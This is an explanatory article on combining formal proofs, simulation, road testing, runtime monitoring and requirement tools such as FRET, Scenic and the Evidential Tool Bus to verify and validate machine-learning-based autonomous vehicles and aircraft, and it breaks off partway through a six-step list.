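# Integrated verification and validation of autonomous systems that use machine learning

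## What is being assured and why one method is not enough

Integrated verification and validation combines several ways of checking a machine, such as proofs, simulations, road tests and monitors, to support one conclusion about whether the machine is fit for use. It matters most for cars, drones, aircraft and robots that depend on software that engineers train from data instead of writing line by line. The established checks assume that somebody wrote down what the software should do, but for trained software, often nobody has.

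### The system and the terms

An autonomous system chooses its own actions to reach a goal, with little human intervention, in surroundings that its designers could not fully predict. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) uses these features to distinguish autonomy from automation. An assembly-line robot may run all day without help, but it is only automated, because engineers control everything it encounters and can therefore predict everything it does.

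Most autonomous systems work as a chain. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) feed a perception stage, which estimates what is around the machine. A planning stage picks a course of action, and a control stage turns it into steering, braking or thrust. The cycle repeats as the machine moves and the scene changes. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian it sees. To follow this rule, perception has to find the pedestrian in the pixels, planning has to decide to stop, and the brakes have to stop the car in the distance available. Engineers describe each step in different terms, so evidence about one does not carry over to the next.

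A learning-enabled component, such as a pedestrian detector, is a part of the system that engineers train on data. The typical vehicle architecture in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) has eight vision components in its perception stage, and the planning and control stages may also contain learned parts.

Machine-learning components lack a written specification. For conventional software, engineers state what the output must be for each permitted input, then compare the actual output with it. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, calls a requirement precise enough for this an "actionable specification". The developer of a bird classifier may have many gigabytes of labelled photographs but no statement of what makes a bird a hummingbird. The examples serve as the specification, and they are always incomplete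 because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and lidar scan. For inputs that fall between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that the component responds smoothly.

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that the system, and the requirements themselves, serve the intended use in the real environment. For example, a detector that is required to find 99 percent of the pedestrians in a test set, and does, passes verification, but it may still fail validation if the requirement and the test set omit wheelchair users. Both checks refer to an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which engineers designed the system, such as roads, weather and speeds. Evidence is a test result, proof, analysis or record with a checkable statement of what it shows. Assurance is the work of providing justified confidence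 that people can rely on the system. Engineers often set out the evidence for that confidence in a structured argument called an assurance case.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, which no number of tests can do. For a network that computes y = f(x), a verification tool tries to show that the output has some property φ for all inputs in a domain D:

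∀x ∈ D: y = f(x) ⇒ φ(x, y)

A common property is local robustness. The engineer picks an input x₀ and asks the tool to show that no input within a distance δ of it changes the network's answer N:

∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀)

If x₀ is a photograph of a pedestrian, this result means that tiny changes to the pixels cannot make the detector lose that pedestrian in that photograph. It does not show how the detector handles other pedestrians, or whether the original answer was right. Goodloe observes that robustness attracts so much research partly because it is one of the few properties that anyone knows how to state. According to the National Academies, these methods also do not scale to large, deep networks, so engineers who verify a big perception network have to rely on testing.

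Simulation lets engineers run very many encounters, including ones too rare or dangerous to stage. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) argues that simulation cannot guarantee correct behaviour in all situations because it covers only a finite number of them. Simulators also differ from reality. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine testing practitioners at nine companies in six countries, who said that how realistic a simulator must be depends on its purpose. They explained that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be useless for testing perception, because it gets materials, reflections and sensor behaviour wrong.

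There is a statistical limit as well. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the probability of failure per scenario as

pfs = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

taken over all scenarios x in the ODD. I(x) is 1 if the vehicle fails in scenario x and 0 if it does not, and Op(x) describes how often x comes up in real operation. Testers who deliberately choose hard scenarios learn about I(x). Unless they also know Op(x), their failure count does not translate into a risk on the road. They may also fix the wrong faults. Zhao and colleagues recall a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation, so that removing one of them would hardly improve safety. Their own models do not show a general winner between testing by chosen scenarios and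 testing by accumulated miles.

Physical testing removes the simulator's approximations. The practitioners in the interviews use test benches with real hardware to find delays and hardware faults, proving grounds to exercise real sensors, and public roads to meet situations that nobody scripted. One of them reported that a trained model can behave differently once engineers have converted and compressed it for the vehicle's computer, a change that tests of the original model would miss. But physical tests are slow and expensive, and some of the failures they reveal are too intermittent to reproduce.

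Runtime monitoring uses software to check stated properties while the system operates, so it can detect problems in situations that the tests did not cover. Like a proof, it needs an actionable specification. In Goodloe's examples, a monitor can check that an aircraft stays inside a permitted area, but it cannot check that a classifier correctly identified a Persian cat. Detecting a problem also does not determine how the system should respond. Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor may detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but it cannot by itself choose between braking earlier, stopping altogether and avoiding the more hazardous roads. A monitor may also depend on learned perception of its own. For example, a detector that decides whether the car is still inside its ODD must use sensor data affected by the same fog as the perception stage it monitors.

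Judging a safety monitor from its operating record is hard. If the monitor makes a car brake and no accident follows, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record only that a classifier, such as a safety monitor, failed, and not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Even an assessor who tries to interpret such logs cautiously can make dangerously optimistic claims about reliability.

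### Why road testing alone cannot settle an accident rate

Leahy and colleagues offer a typical safety requirement: fewer than one accident per million hours of driving, in daylight, on major highways. Suppose a developer wants to demonstrate this by driving alone, and suppose that accidents occur independently at a constant rate λ. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To claim the target with 95 percent confidence, the developer needs a T so long that a fleet with a true rate of one per million hours would have had only a 5 percent chance of getting through it without an accident:

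e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3.0 × 10⁶ hours

A hundred vehicles running without pause cover about 877,000 hours a year, so they need about 3.4 years to meet this requirement. Only daylight hours count, which roughly doubles the time. A single accident raises the total to about 4.7 million hours, even if the system is good enough. Deaths are rarer than accidents, so showing that a system rarely causes them takes far more driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating reliability in terms of injuries and fatalities would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions.

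The weak point of the calculation is its assumption of a constant accident rate. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), this assumption requires a "finalised" vehicle in unchanging surroundings, but developers typically update their vehicles during road testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires that the testing behind a reliability claim use the same version of the software, and that every new version undergo some road testing. If the hundred vehicles receive an update each month, each version collects only about 73,000 hours. By the same formula, a month without accidents supports a claim of one accident per 24,000 hours, which is about forty times weaker than the target.

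*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes a Bayesian method in which an assessor who is already fairly confident in the vehicle may need only a feasible amount of driving to confirm that confidence. The initial confidence needs its own evidence, which could come from proofs, simulations and records of the development process. Leahy and colleagues similarly argue that waiting for statistics would leave unverified vehicles on the road for a long time, so engineers have to break the accident rate down into requirements on sensors, decisions and brakes that they can check beforehand.

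### A proof about a collision-avoidance network

A 2023 study of a Boeing neural network shows what a proof can add to testing. The small network steers an aircraft around another aircraft, the "intruder", and back to its course. It had learned by trial and error in a simulator and had already flown in a controlled experiment with two real aircraft. Engineers then examined it with Marabou, a program that checks whether any input in a given range makes a network's output break a given rule. Marabou turns this question into a set of constraints, then either finds such an input or proves that none exists.

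Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reported one result of each kind. The network always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but it does not turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum permitted distance.

That distance was 2,000 metres, and the engineers found the fault by examining this boundary. No general procedure can decide whether a network will keep two aircraft apart over a whole flight when the aircraft's motion is non-linear, so the engineers checked only whether, with the aircraft exactly 2,000 metres apart, the network ever lets the distance shrink when a different turn would have prevented it. They tried a range of intruder angles and found violations at every one. The network also met expectations in only one of six standard encounters, and at one test point a small disturbance of its inputs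 changed a strong left turn into a right turn. The likely explanation is that the training simulator rarely brought the aircraft close to the boundary.

Even the favourable result covers less than "always" suggests. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so the engineers had to hold one input, the bearing to the goal, constant in each analysis. More importantly, the proof covers only a function that computes a rate of turn from eight numbers. It does not show whether the sensors report those numbers correctly, whether the aircraft turns as commanded, or whether a series of sensible turns results in a safe encounter. It also does not show whether 2,000 metres was the right distance to require, which is a question of validation.

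Researchers have closed part of this gap by proving properties of the network and the aircraft together. Julian combined bounds on a network's output with bounds on how the aircraft can move, and proved safety for networks modelled on ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems. When Julian loosened the bounds on motion, potentially unsafe encounters appeared. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) covers five networks, the aircraft's dynamics and the logic that switches between the networks, and reports guaranteed safety in every scenario it proposed. These results are much stronger than a proof about a network alone, but they still depend on assumptions about how aircraft move, which flight data or a monitor has to support.

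Cofer's demonstration system used a monitor of this kind. It predicted the paths of both aircraft, compared the network's plan with a conventional backup planner's, and chose between the two plans. The engineers also ran it with a deliberately defective network.

### What developers do in practice

Figures on everyday practice are scarce. The best-known survey, *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025), reports answers collected between April and June 2019. Only 12 percent of the 58 autonomous components in the survey used machine learning, so it describes practice before learned components became common.

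The questions on verification and validation came late in the questionnaire, and only 32 to 37 people answered most of them. Of 32 respondents, 56 percent had specifically verified and validated the autonomous functions of their system. With so few answers, the true share could be anywhere from about 40 to 70 percent even if the respondents were a random sample, which they were not. The most common methods were simulation-based testing, unit and integration testing, and manual review, at 18 to 20 percent each, while automated analysis of models was at 3 percent. Of 41 respondents, 24 percent said their system had gone through certification. In 2019, checking of autonomous functions was probably far from universal, and proof-like methods were probably rare.

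The 2026 interviews by Song and colleagues better reflect current practice, though nine people are too few to represent the industry. Nearly all the interviewees combine simulation with hardware and vehicle tests. None could name an agreed rule for when testing is enough. They rely on requirements, coverage figures and mileage, and on experience where those are not enough to decide. Time and budget also affect when they stop testing.

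### Three problems of integration

Results from different tools can be hard to combine because they may concern different versions of the network. A proof may cover the network as it left training, a simulation may use a later version, and the vehicle may run a compressed copy of either. Each result also depends on its own assumptions about speed, weather or sensor error. Before combining results, engineers must establish that all of them apply to the same component under compatible conditions, and that one tool's assumptions have been checked by another. Engineers can record these dependencies as contracts, which specify the behaviour a component guarantees whenever certain assumptions hold.

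New methods also have to fit existing processes. Makers of aircraft software trace each piece of code to a requirement and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Cofer argues that neither practice works for a neural network, because tests reach full coverage too easily without exposing unintended behaviour, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 research methods to 21 practitioners at one carmaker. The practitioners found most of them relevant, but many of the company's test scenarios were recordings that engineers could not freely alter, and some methods needed more engineering work than the existing toolchain could easily absorb. Practitioners there had also listed 12 open questions, including how to reuse safety evidence across rapid software updates.

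People who did not produce the evidence often have to judge it. Leahy and colleagues list developers, investors, regulators, certification agencies, insurers, users and bystanders as having an interest in the result, and argue that each needs it in a different form. Yet one practitioner in the 2026 interviews complained that developers of self-driving cars rarely publish comparable results, sensor configurations or test procedures. A regulator who receives only a pass rate cannot tell which software version it applies to, which conditions the tests covered, or whether the failures were false alarms or missed pedestrians.

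## Stating requirements and operating conditions for both people and tools

People who use different tools have to agree on the requirement and the operating conditions before they can combine their results, and they have to write both in a form that people can read and programs can process. Suppose one team proves that a car's planner always brakes in time, and another finds in simulation that the pedestrian detector misses one person in a thousand. They can't combine these results if the first team measured distance from the front bumper and the second from the centre of the car, or if the proof assumed a dry road and the simulation included rain.

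### Splitting a simple rule

A rough calculation shows what perception, planning and braking each have to contribute to the rule from Leahy and colleagues, "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". Let the car approach a standing pedestrian at speed v. Let τ be the longest delay between a change in the scene and full braking, a the deceleration that the brakes achieve, and ε the largest error in the estimated distance. Ten feet is 3.05 metres, so the planner has to order full braking as soon as the estimated distance falls to

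d = 3.05 + ε + vτ + v²/2a

At 10 metres per second, with a delay of half a second, a deceleration of 6 m/s² and an error of one metre, d is about 17.4 metres.

| Part | What it must do | Units | Suitable logic | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Detect the pedestrian and estimate the distance to within ε | Pixels, metres | Probability, since every detector makes mistakes | Share of pedestrians missed, distance error |
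| Planning | Order full braking whenever the estimate is d or less | Metres, metres per second, clock ticks | Temporal logic, which describes what holds over time | Whether any sequence of inputs breaks the rule |
| Braking | Reach deceleration a within the time allowed | Seconds, m/s² | Equations of continuous motion | Stopping distance on wet and dry roads |

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides an emergency-braking system into a distance error, a danger threshold and a loss of speed.

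The word "see" in this rule is ambiguous. If it refers to the detector's output, a car whose detector never reports anyone satisfies the rule. If it refers to a person who is actually there, the planner's engineers cannot verify the rule on their own, because the planner receives only the detector's output.

Probabilities can also change meaning between levels. Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian in 99 percent of images, and the car takes ten images while it can still stop. That detection rate is compatible with very different chances of missing the person in all ten. The chance is 10⁻²⁰ if the misses are independent, but one in a hundred if the detector misses the same people every time, perhaps those in dark coats.

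Even the distance is open to interpretation. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, a set of rules and scenarios for testing driving software, write the clearance from people on the road as

G(∀j ∈ V: d(p₀, pⱼ) > D)

G means "at every moment of the test", V is the set of people on the road, p₀ and pⱼ are the outlines of the car and of person j, and D is the required distance. The rule specifies where to measure the distance from but doesn't consider whether the car has stopped, so a pedestrian who walks up to a parked car causes a violation. Chang and colleagues found a similar problem in a scenario where several pedestrians came close to a moving car. Their default rules favoured swerving away, but most people who judged the scenario preferred the car to hold its course.

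They also measured how much the wording of a rule matters, using a public dataset in which people had chosen between pairs of driving trajectories. One rule required the whole car to stay on the correct side of the road. When they applied it only to the car's centre, 69 of the preferred trajectories changed, and agreement with the human choices fell from 81 to 79 percent. Two teams that both test "staying on the correct side" may therefore rank the same software differently because they define the rule differently.

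### How FRET turns a sentence into logic

NASA's *FRET*, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, is an open-source program for writing requirements in a restricted English called FRETish. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) describes FRETish's current grammar, in which a sentence has up to seven fields. The planner's part of the pedestrian rule could read: "In urban mode, whenever pedestrian_close the Planner shall with probability >= 0.99 immediately satisfy full_braking."

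- **Scope** (in urban mode) limits the requirement to certain modes of operation.
- **Condition** (whenever pedestrian_close) states what triggers it.
- **Component** (the Planner) names the part that has to comply.
- **Shall** marks the sentence as a requirement.
- **Probability** (>= 0.99) sets a bound on how likely the timed response must be.
- **Timing** (immediately) states when the response is due.
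- **Response** (full_braking) states what must then be true.

Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. The combination of the other fields selects one of 560 templates. FRET fetches the formula stored for that template and inserts the engineer's variables. Without the scope and the probability, and with p for pedestrian_close and q for full_braking, the example becomes

G(p ⇒ q)

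Small changes of wording matter a great deal here. In FRETish, "whenever" applies at every moment when the condition is true, and "upon" only at the moment when it becomes true. With "upon", the formula is

G((¬p ∧ Xp) ⇒ Xq) ∧ (p ⇒ q)

where X means "at the next moment". A planner that brakes for a single tick of the clock and then releases the brakes, with the pedestrian still in front of the car, satisfies this version. An engineer who leaves out the timing gets "eventually" by default, and a car that stops only after hitting the pedestrian satisfies that.

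The position of the probability matters too. Mavridou and colleagues considered applying it to the whole sentence and decided against it. If a pedestrian steps out on one drive in a thousand, a car that never brakes for pedestrians still obeys "whenever a pedestrian is close, brake" on 99.9 percent of its drives. They therefore attached the bound to the response:

P≥1[G(p ⇒ P≥0.99[q])]

Now the 99 percent applies each time a pedestrian is close.

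Even experts make mistakes in such formulas. Mavridou and colleagues tested theirs on randomly generated models, comparing the result from PRISM, a program that checks probabilistic models, with an answer computed separately. The tests showed that an early version imposed no constraint if a mode of operation never ended. In the final version, they could express 334 (85 percent) of 391 requirements taken from publications, a benchmark collection and an aircraft project. But they had collected only requirements that the target logic could already express, so the share among ordinary engineering requirements could be lower. FRETish cannot express, for example, that something must happen between 0.5 and 2 seconds from now.

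FRETish's lack of quantifiers, words such as "every" and "some", is a more serious limit for the pedestrian rule. An engineer can write "pedestrian_close" in FRETish but cannot write "every pedestrian" as Chang and colleagues do. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) needed quantifiers in two of the four case studies in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, and in one they had to add them by hand after the translation. FRET's usual logics also treat time as a series of steps, which suits the planner better than the brakes. *Defining Contracts for Autonomous Hybrid Systems in Structured Natural Language* extends FRET to differential dynamic logic, which can describe continuous motion.

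### Examples at three levels

A NASA report written to inform aviation regulators, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), applies FRET to a taxiing aircraft. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, called the cross-track error (cte), from camera images. The report gives requirements for the aircraft, for the component that contains the network, and for the network itself.

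| Level | Meaning in English | FRETish |
|---|---|---|
| System | The aircraft is extremely unlikely to leave the taxiway | The aircraft shall with probability <= 0.001 eventually satisfy absReal(cte) > 8 |
| Component | After each image, an estimate very probably follows in time | Upon imageReceived the component shall with probability >= 0.98 within T seconds outputCTE |
| Model | The network's output does not jump about | The DNN shall always satisfy absReal(output - preReal(output)) <= theta |

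Meeting the two lower requirements does not guarantee the first. A component can deliver every estimate on time even if all of them are wrong, and a network's output can be steady because it never changes. Engineers need further requirements on accuracy and steering, and an argument that meeting all the lower requirements would keep the aircraft within eight metres of the centreline. FRET lets them record one requirement as the "parent" of another, but as Farrell and colleagues point out, it does not check that the two are logically related.

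The translation from English can also go wrong. One system requirement in the NASA report is that the aircraft should be extremely unlikely to turn by more than a prescribed angle. The FRETish version gives a probability of at most 0.002 to a heading error of 35 degrees or less. Read literally, this means the aircraft must point in the wrong direction almost all the time. *Exploring Requirement Specification for Software that Learns* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) states a similar requirement with the correct inequality. In another of the NASA report's examples, the English requirement is that a network's error must never exceed 0.01, but the FRETish version requires only that the error fall to 0.01 or less within one second. Both FRETish versions are grammatically valid, so a grammar check would accept them.

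### What the analysis finds

FRET offers several ways to catch such mistakes. It shows what each formula means in words and diagrams, and lets the engineer vary the inputs over time and see whether the requirement holds. Farrell and colleagues' industrial partners found that the diagrams helped them see their systems differently. FRET can also check whether a set of requirements is realisable, meaning that some implementation could satisfy all of them whatever the environment does.

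Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used these functions on a robot that helps people dress. They began with 146 English requirements derived from a hazard analysis and ended with 117 distinct FRETish ones, after splitting some and merging others that specified the same behaviour. They had to replace vague words with numbers. In one requirement "timely" became 30 seconds, and a "high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. The numbers came from an expert's experience with laboratory dressing experiments. Readers can now object that a robot may miss one collision in ten and still comply, which they could not do when the required accuracy was only "high".

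The realisability check found a conflict between requirements. Under one requirement, the robot had to confirm a command immediately if there was any ambiguity or risk, while under two others it had to use several channels, such as speech and gesture, before confirming. The check also showed that many requirements left the robot's initial state undefined. However, it timed out on some groups of requirements, and it ignores probabilities, so it cannot detect conflicts that lie only in the requirements' percentages. "Immediately" here means on the same tick of the model's clock, regardless of how long the physical robot takes to react.

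All this takes experts' time. Chakraborty and colleagues spent about ten hours with the dressing expert over ten weeks. Mavridou and colleagues needed about 30 hours of discussion with a partner who already knew formal logic to confirm 21 requirements for an aircraft's perception system.

### From operating conditions to test scenes

A requirement holds only under stated conditions, and an operational design domain (ODD) written in ordinary words can be too vague to distinguish conditions that affect performance. Agogino and colleagues describe a neural network for aircraft taxiing that was trained only on images taken at 9 a.m. Its performance dropped sharply after about 2 p.m., when the light and shadows changed. An ODD that specified only "daylight" would include both times. An ODD that engineers can test needs parameters with units and limits, such as sun elevation in degrees, light level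 in lux, rainfall in millimetres per hour and vehicle speed.

An ODD that limits each parameter separately may still include combinations in which the system fails. When Agogino and colleagues mapped the starting positions and headings from which the aircraft taxied safely, they found that the range of safe headings depended on the starting position.

Scenic, a programming language for describing surroundings, can represent such combinations. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defines a scenario as a probability distribution over scenes and over what the people and vehicles in them do. The line `Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))` places a car 20 to 40 metres ahead of the camera and up to 10 metres to either side. Each run draws new values, and a simulator turns them into a scene. The programmer can add constraints that rule out impossible scenes, or write one general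 scenario for the whole ODD and search it for failures.

To test the pedestrian rule, an engineer could draw values from suitable ranges for the car's speed, the pedestrian's walking speed and the moment the pedestrian steps out. Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023), in *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*, added three-dimensional shapes and a visibility test that accounts for objects blocking the view. With these, the engineer can also specify a child half hidden behind a parked van.

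A distribution written in a scenario may not match real traffic. `Range` makes all values equally likely, but in real traffic some are more common than others. Some Scenic parameters have no fixed distribution, so that a search program can steer them towards failures. Chang and colleagues ran such searches on two driving programs, and in each group of tests between 77 and 99 percent of the samples broke at least one rule. These percentages do not estimate how often the programs would fail on the road, because the search was designed to find failures and the rules included minor ones about comfort. Estimating risk requires the operational frequencies Op(x) from the previous section, which engineers have to measure in traffic.

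### Formats for exchanging networks, properties and scenarios

Engineers commonly pass trained networks between tools in ONNX, a file format that lists a network's operations and weights. As of 2026, ONNX still has no formal semantics (a mathematical definition of what each operation computes), so two tools can read the same file and analyse slightly different functions.

VNN-LIB is a common format for the properties that network verifiers check, such as "for all inputs in this range, the output stays below 1.1". *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) gives the language a precise syntax, type system and semantics. It defines only what a network format must supply, instead of depending on ONNX, so it can work with successive versions of ONNX. It also allows a semantics that uses exact real numbers, but a proof under that semantics may not hold on the vehicle's computer, which rounds its results. VNN-LIB describes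 the numbers that enter and leave networks, so it can express that a small change to an image leaves the answer the same, but not that the image contains a pedestrian or that the car stops in time.

FRET turns requirements into formulas for several model checkers and for tools that build runtime monitors. Other tools require manual translation, as when Farrell and colleagues translated FRETish for two proof tools, Event-B and Dafny. Each manual translation adds a risk that two tools will check different requirements.

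Driving scenarios can be written in several formats. The standards body ASAM maintains OpenDRIVE for road layouts and OpenSCENARIO for the movements of traffic. Scenic is an open-source research language that works with several simulators, and Chang and colleagues have published 227 scenarios in it, 27 of them based on Californian collision reports. Scenic mainly describes geometry and behaviour and leaves rendering to the simulator, so the same program can produce the same arrangement of cars in two simulators but different images.

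### The word "pedestrian"

None of these languages defines what counts as a pedestrian. In FRETish, pedestrian_close is a variable that is either true or false, and its value must come from outside the formula. In a simulator, it comes from the list of objects in the scene; in recorded data, from a person who labelled the images; and on the road, from the detector itself. A team that checks the same formula in all three settings can therefore be testing three different requirements. For example, a person pushing a bicycle may count as a pedestrian in the simulator and a cyclist in the labels, while the detector may miss them entirely.

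Formal scenarios can make this gap harder to notice. Chang and colleagues selected 100 scenarios to represent 3,232 combinations of manoeuvres by a car, two other vehicles and a pedestrian. The selection includes every type of manoeuvre, and each omitted combination differs from a selected one in at most two of seven entries. But pedestrians in this scheme only cross the street or walk along the pavement, so tests could cover the scheme fully without ever including a wheelchair user or a child in a carnival costume.

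The rest of a requirement's meaning depends on the data. Agogino and colleagues observe that requirements on data, such as whether a training set covers the real range of lighting, weather and terrain, are usually not formal properties. Many requirements for learned software refer to data directly. In their 2024 paper, Mavridou and colleagues quote one from a NASA project that sets a minimum accuracy on the training images and another on the test images. Nobody can tell what such a requirement means without the images and the instructions given to their labellers.

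Engineers can formalise parts of the data requirement by setting a minimum number of examples for each distance, light level and degree of concealment. Fremont and colleagues suspected that a car detector did badly when one car partly hid another, so they wrote a Scenic program to generate such scenes and confirmed it. Replacing some of the training images with scenes of this kind greatly improved the detector's results on overlapping cars without harming its results on the original test images. The method worked because they already suspected that overlap was a problem. It does not identify the other cases that a complete data requirement would include.

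A usable requirement for the detector must therefore specify the versions of the dataset and labelling instructions, along with the formula and the ODD. If the labellers start counting people on scooters as cyclists, the requirement changes, even though every formula in FRET stays the same.

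## Connecting separate tools in one workflow

A team checking a pedestrian detector might write the detector's requirements in FRET, describe test scenes in Scenic, analyse part of its neural network with Marabou, and simulate the whole car. These tools use different file formats, so the team has to convert one tool's output into the next one's input. It also has to run the tools in the right order and record which version of the detector each result applies to.

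The amount of conversion depends on how the team connects the tools. If each of n tools exchanges data with all the others, and a converter works in one direction only, the team needs n(n − 1) converters. For ten tools that makes

10 × 9 = 90

With a common interface, the team needs ten wrappers, one for each tool. A wrapper is a small program that lets a framework run an outside tool and record its output in a common form. Adding an eleventh tool would require 20 more converters in the direct design, but only one more wrapper with the common interface.

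Ninety converters is an upper limit. Ten tools that pass data down a chain need only nine, which is fewer than the ten wrappers. The comparison also assumes that a common form can carry everything the tools exchange, which is often the hardest part to achieve.

### Direct links between tools

Linking tools directly can work very well for a single job. Rushby (2005), in *An Evidential Tool Bus*, describes LAST, a program that generates tests for aircraft software. Its developers added 1,000 lines of code to one existing tool and 2,000 to another, then changed 2,000 lines in a third to tie them together. Within minutes, LAST produced tests with almost full coverage for parts of a Boeing autopilot simulator. But those 5,000 lines work only for this combination of tools, and a new version of any of the three may break them.

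Direct links can also lose information. When a model checker finds that a design breaks a rule, it normally returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the violation. Rushby (2006), in *Harnessing Disruptive Innovation in Formal Verification*, explains that the theorem prover PVS has a built-in model checker but cannot show users these steps, because PVS accepts only a truth value or a list of remaining sub-goals from its components.

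Many teams connect their tools with scripts. Rushby (2012), in *HACMS Ground Team Integration*, complains that the results are usually one-offs that others can hardly replicate, even though an aircraft maker may have to revisit a modified design 50 years later.

Direct links are still better when tools interact very closely. The parts of some solvers exchange billions of messages in one analysis, while Rushby proposed his alternative for tools that interact between one and a few thousand times.

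### A shared store of evidence

Tools can also stay separate and store their results in one place. One such store is the Rapid Assurance Curation Kit (RACK), from GE Aerospace and the software company Galois. According to Vanderbilt University's *Now Available on the ARCOS Tool Portal*, RACK combines data from requirements tools, code repositories, modelling platforms and build systems in a knowledge graph, a database that records how items relate to each other.

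*DesCert* (2022), a project on evidence for certifying aircraft software, uses a graph schema with agents (people or organisations), activities (such as running a test) and artefacts (such as a requirement or a test result), connected by fixed relations. For a pedestrian detector, the graph could record that a certain supplier ran version 3 of the detector in simulation and that the run generated a report. Engineers can follow the links from a requirement to the design, data and evidence that bear on it, which is called traceability. They can also search for gaps, such as a test result with no link to a requirement.

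RACK organises evidence that other programs have produced, so it does not ensure that they run in the right order. Its links are also only as accurate as the programs that enter them. If an import script labels a report with the wrong version of the detector, the graph can mislead users even if it satisfies every rule of the schema.

### Rules applied to a system model

Another design centres on a model of the system. *Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool that builds an assurance case from a model in AADL, a language for describing the hardware, software and connections of an embedded system. Engineers write general rules about what justifies a claim, and Resolute applies each one wherever it fits in the model. It can also call outside analysis tools as it applies the rules.

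In one example, a drone's motor controller should receive messages only from the ground station. The rules trace each connection backwards from the motor controller and require every command to have passed through a decryption component. Resolute applied the same rules to two versions of the model. The claim held in one but failed in the other, where a safety controller could send messages that bypassed decryption. When the engineers moved to a model of the real drone, with seven times as many software components, they had to change very few rules, although they had to replace those that could not handle loops in the data flow.

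Resolute's conclusions apply to the model, and the drone may differ from it. For example, under one rule, a program's memory counts as protected if the model lists seL4, a highly secure operating-system kernel, as its operating system. If somebody installs a different system on the drone without updating the model, the argument still succeeds. Gacek and colleagues also stress that users may write any rules they like, so experts still have to review the resulting argument.

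### Build and continuous-integration software

Software companies already use programs that run long series of tasks in the right order. Build tools such as Gradle work out which tasks depend on which, and continuous-integration servers such as Jenkins repeat builds and tests whenever the code changes. A framework that runs on top of such a program does not need its own scheduler.

The ALC Toolchain from Vanderbilt University uses Gradle in this way. *Workflow Automation for Cyber Physical System Development Processes* (Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates it on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline on the seafloor. One neural network labels every pixel of the sonar image, and another steers the vehicle. The developer draws a workflow as a graph of jobs, and the toolchain passes the output of each job to the next. The largest example generates training data in a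 simulator, trains the image network with different settings, trains a monitor that rates how similar a new image is to the training data, and then evaluates the whole vehicle. Setting up this workflow took a developer less than an hour, and running it took several hours of computing.

If a job fails, the toolchain reports the error and stops. Once the developer fixes the problem, it resumes from that job without repeating the earlier ones. It cannot recover by itself, so an overnight failure may leave the computers idle until somebody notices.

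The workflow also includes a script that picks out the scenarios in which the vehicle performed badly and adds them to the training data. This is a sensible way to improve a network, but those scenarios can no longer serve as an independent test of it. Developers who want to use the final score as evidence need to calculate it on scenarios kept entirely out of this process.

Hartsell and colleagues stored all models in a version-controlled database but left a closer connection between workflows and assurance cases to future work. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) notes that individual parts of a safety case in the toolchain can link to system models, test results and proofs. Such a link helps a reviewer find a result but does not establish that the result supports the claim.

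### How the Evidential Tool Bus works

The Evidential Tool Bus (ETB) treats each tool as a service that a central framework can call. It also records why the framework called the tool and what came back. Its rules use a variant of Datalog, a simple logic language in which "A :- B, C" means that A holds if B and C both hold. With the names spelled out, an example from Rushby's 2012 talk amounts to this:

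`proved(File, Module, Property) :- format_ok(File), model_checked(File, Property), never_stuck(File, Module)`

The goal on the left is to prove a property of a design stored in a file. The rule lists three sub-goals: the file must be in the right format, a model checker must prove the property, and another check must show that the module cannot get stuck. ETB handles such a goal in six steps.

1. A user submits the goal as a query, leaving a variable for anything that the tools should supply.
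2. ETB finds a rule for the goal and works through its sub-goals from left to right.
3. If a sub-goal has a rule of its own, ETB breaks it down further. If it belongs to a tool, ETB finds a server that has the tool and starts the wrapper.
4. The wrapper runs the tool and fills in the variables. The completed statement is a claim, such as "this formula is satisfiable".
5. ETB stores the claim in a table and identifies each file by its name and its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. If anybody alters the file, the code no longer matches.
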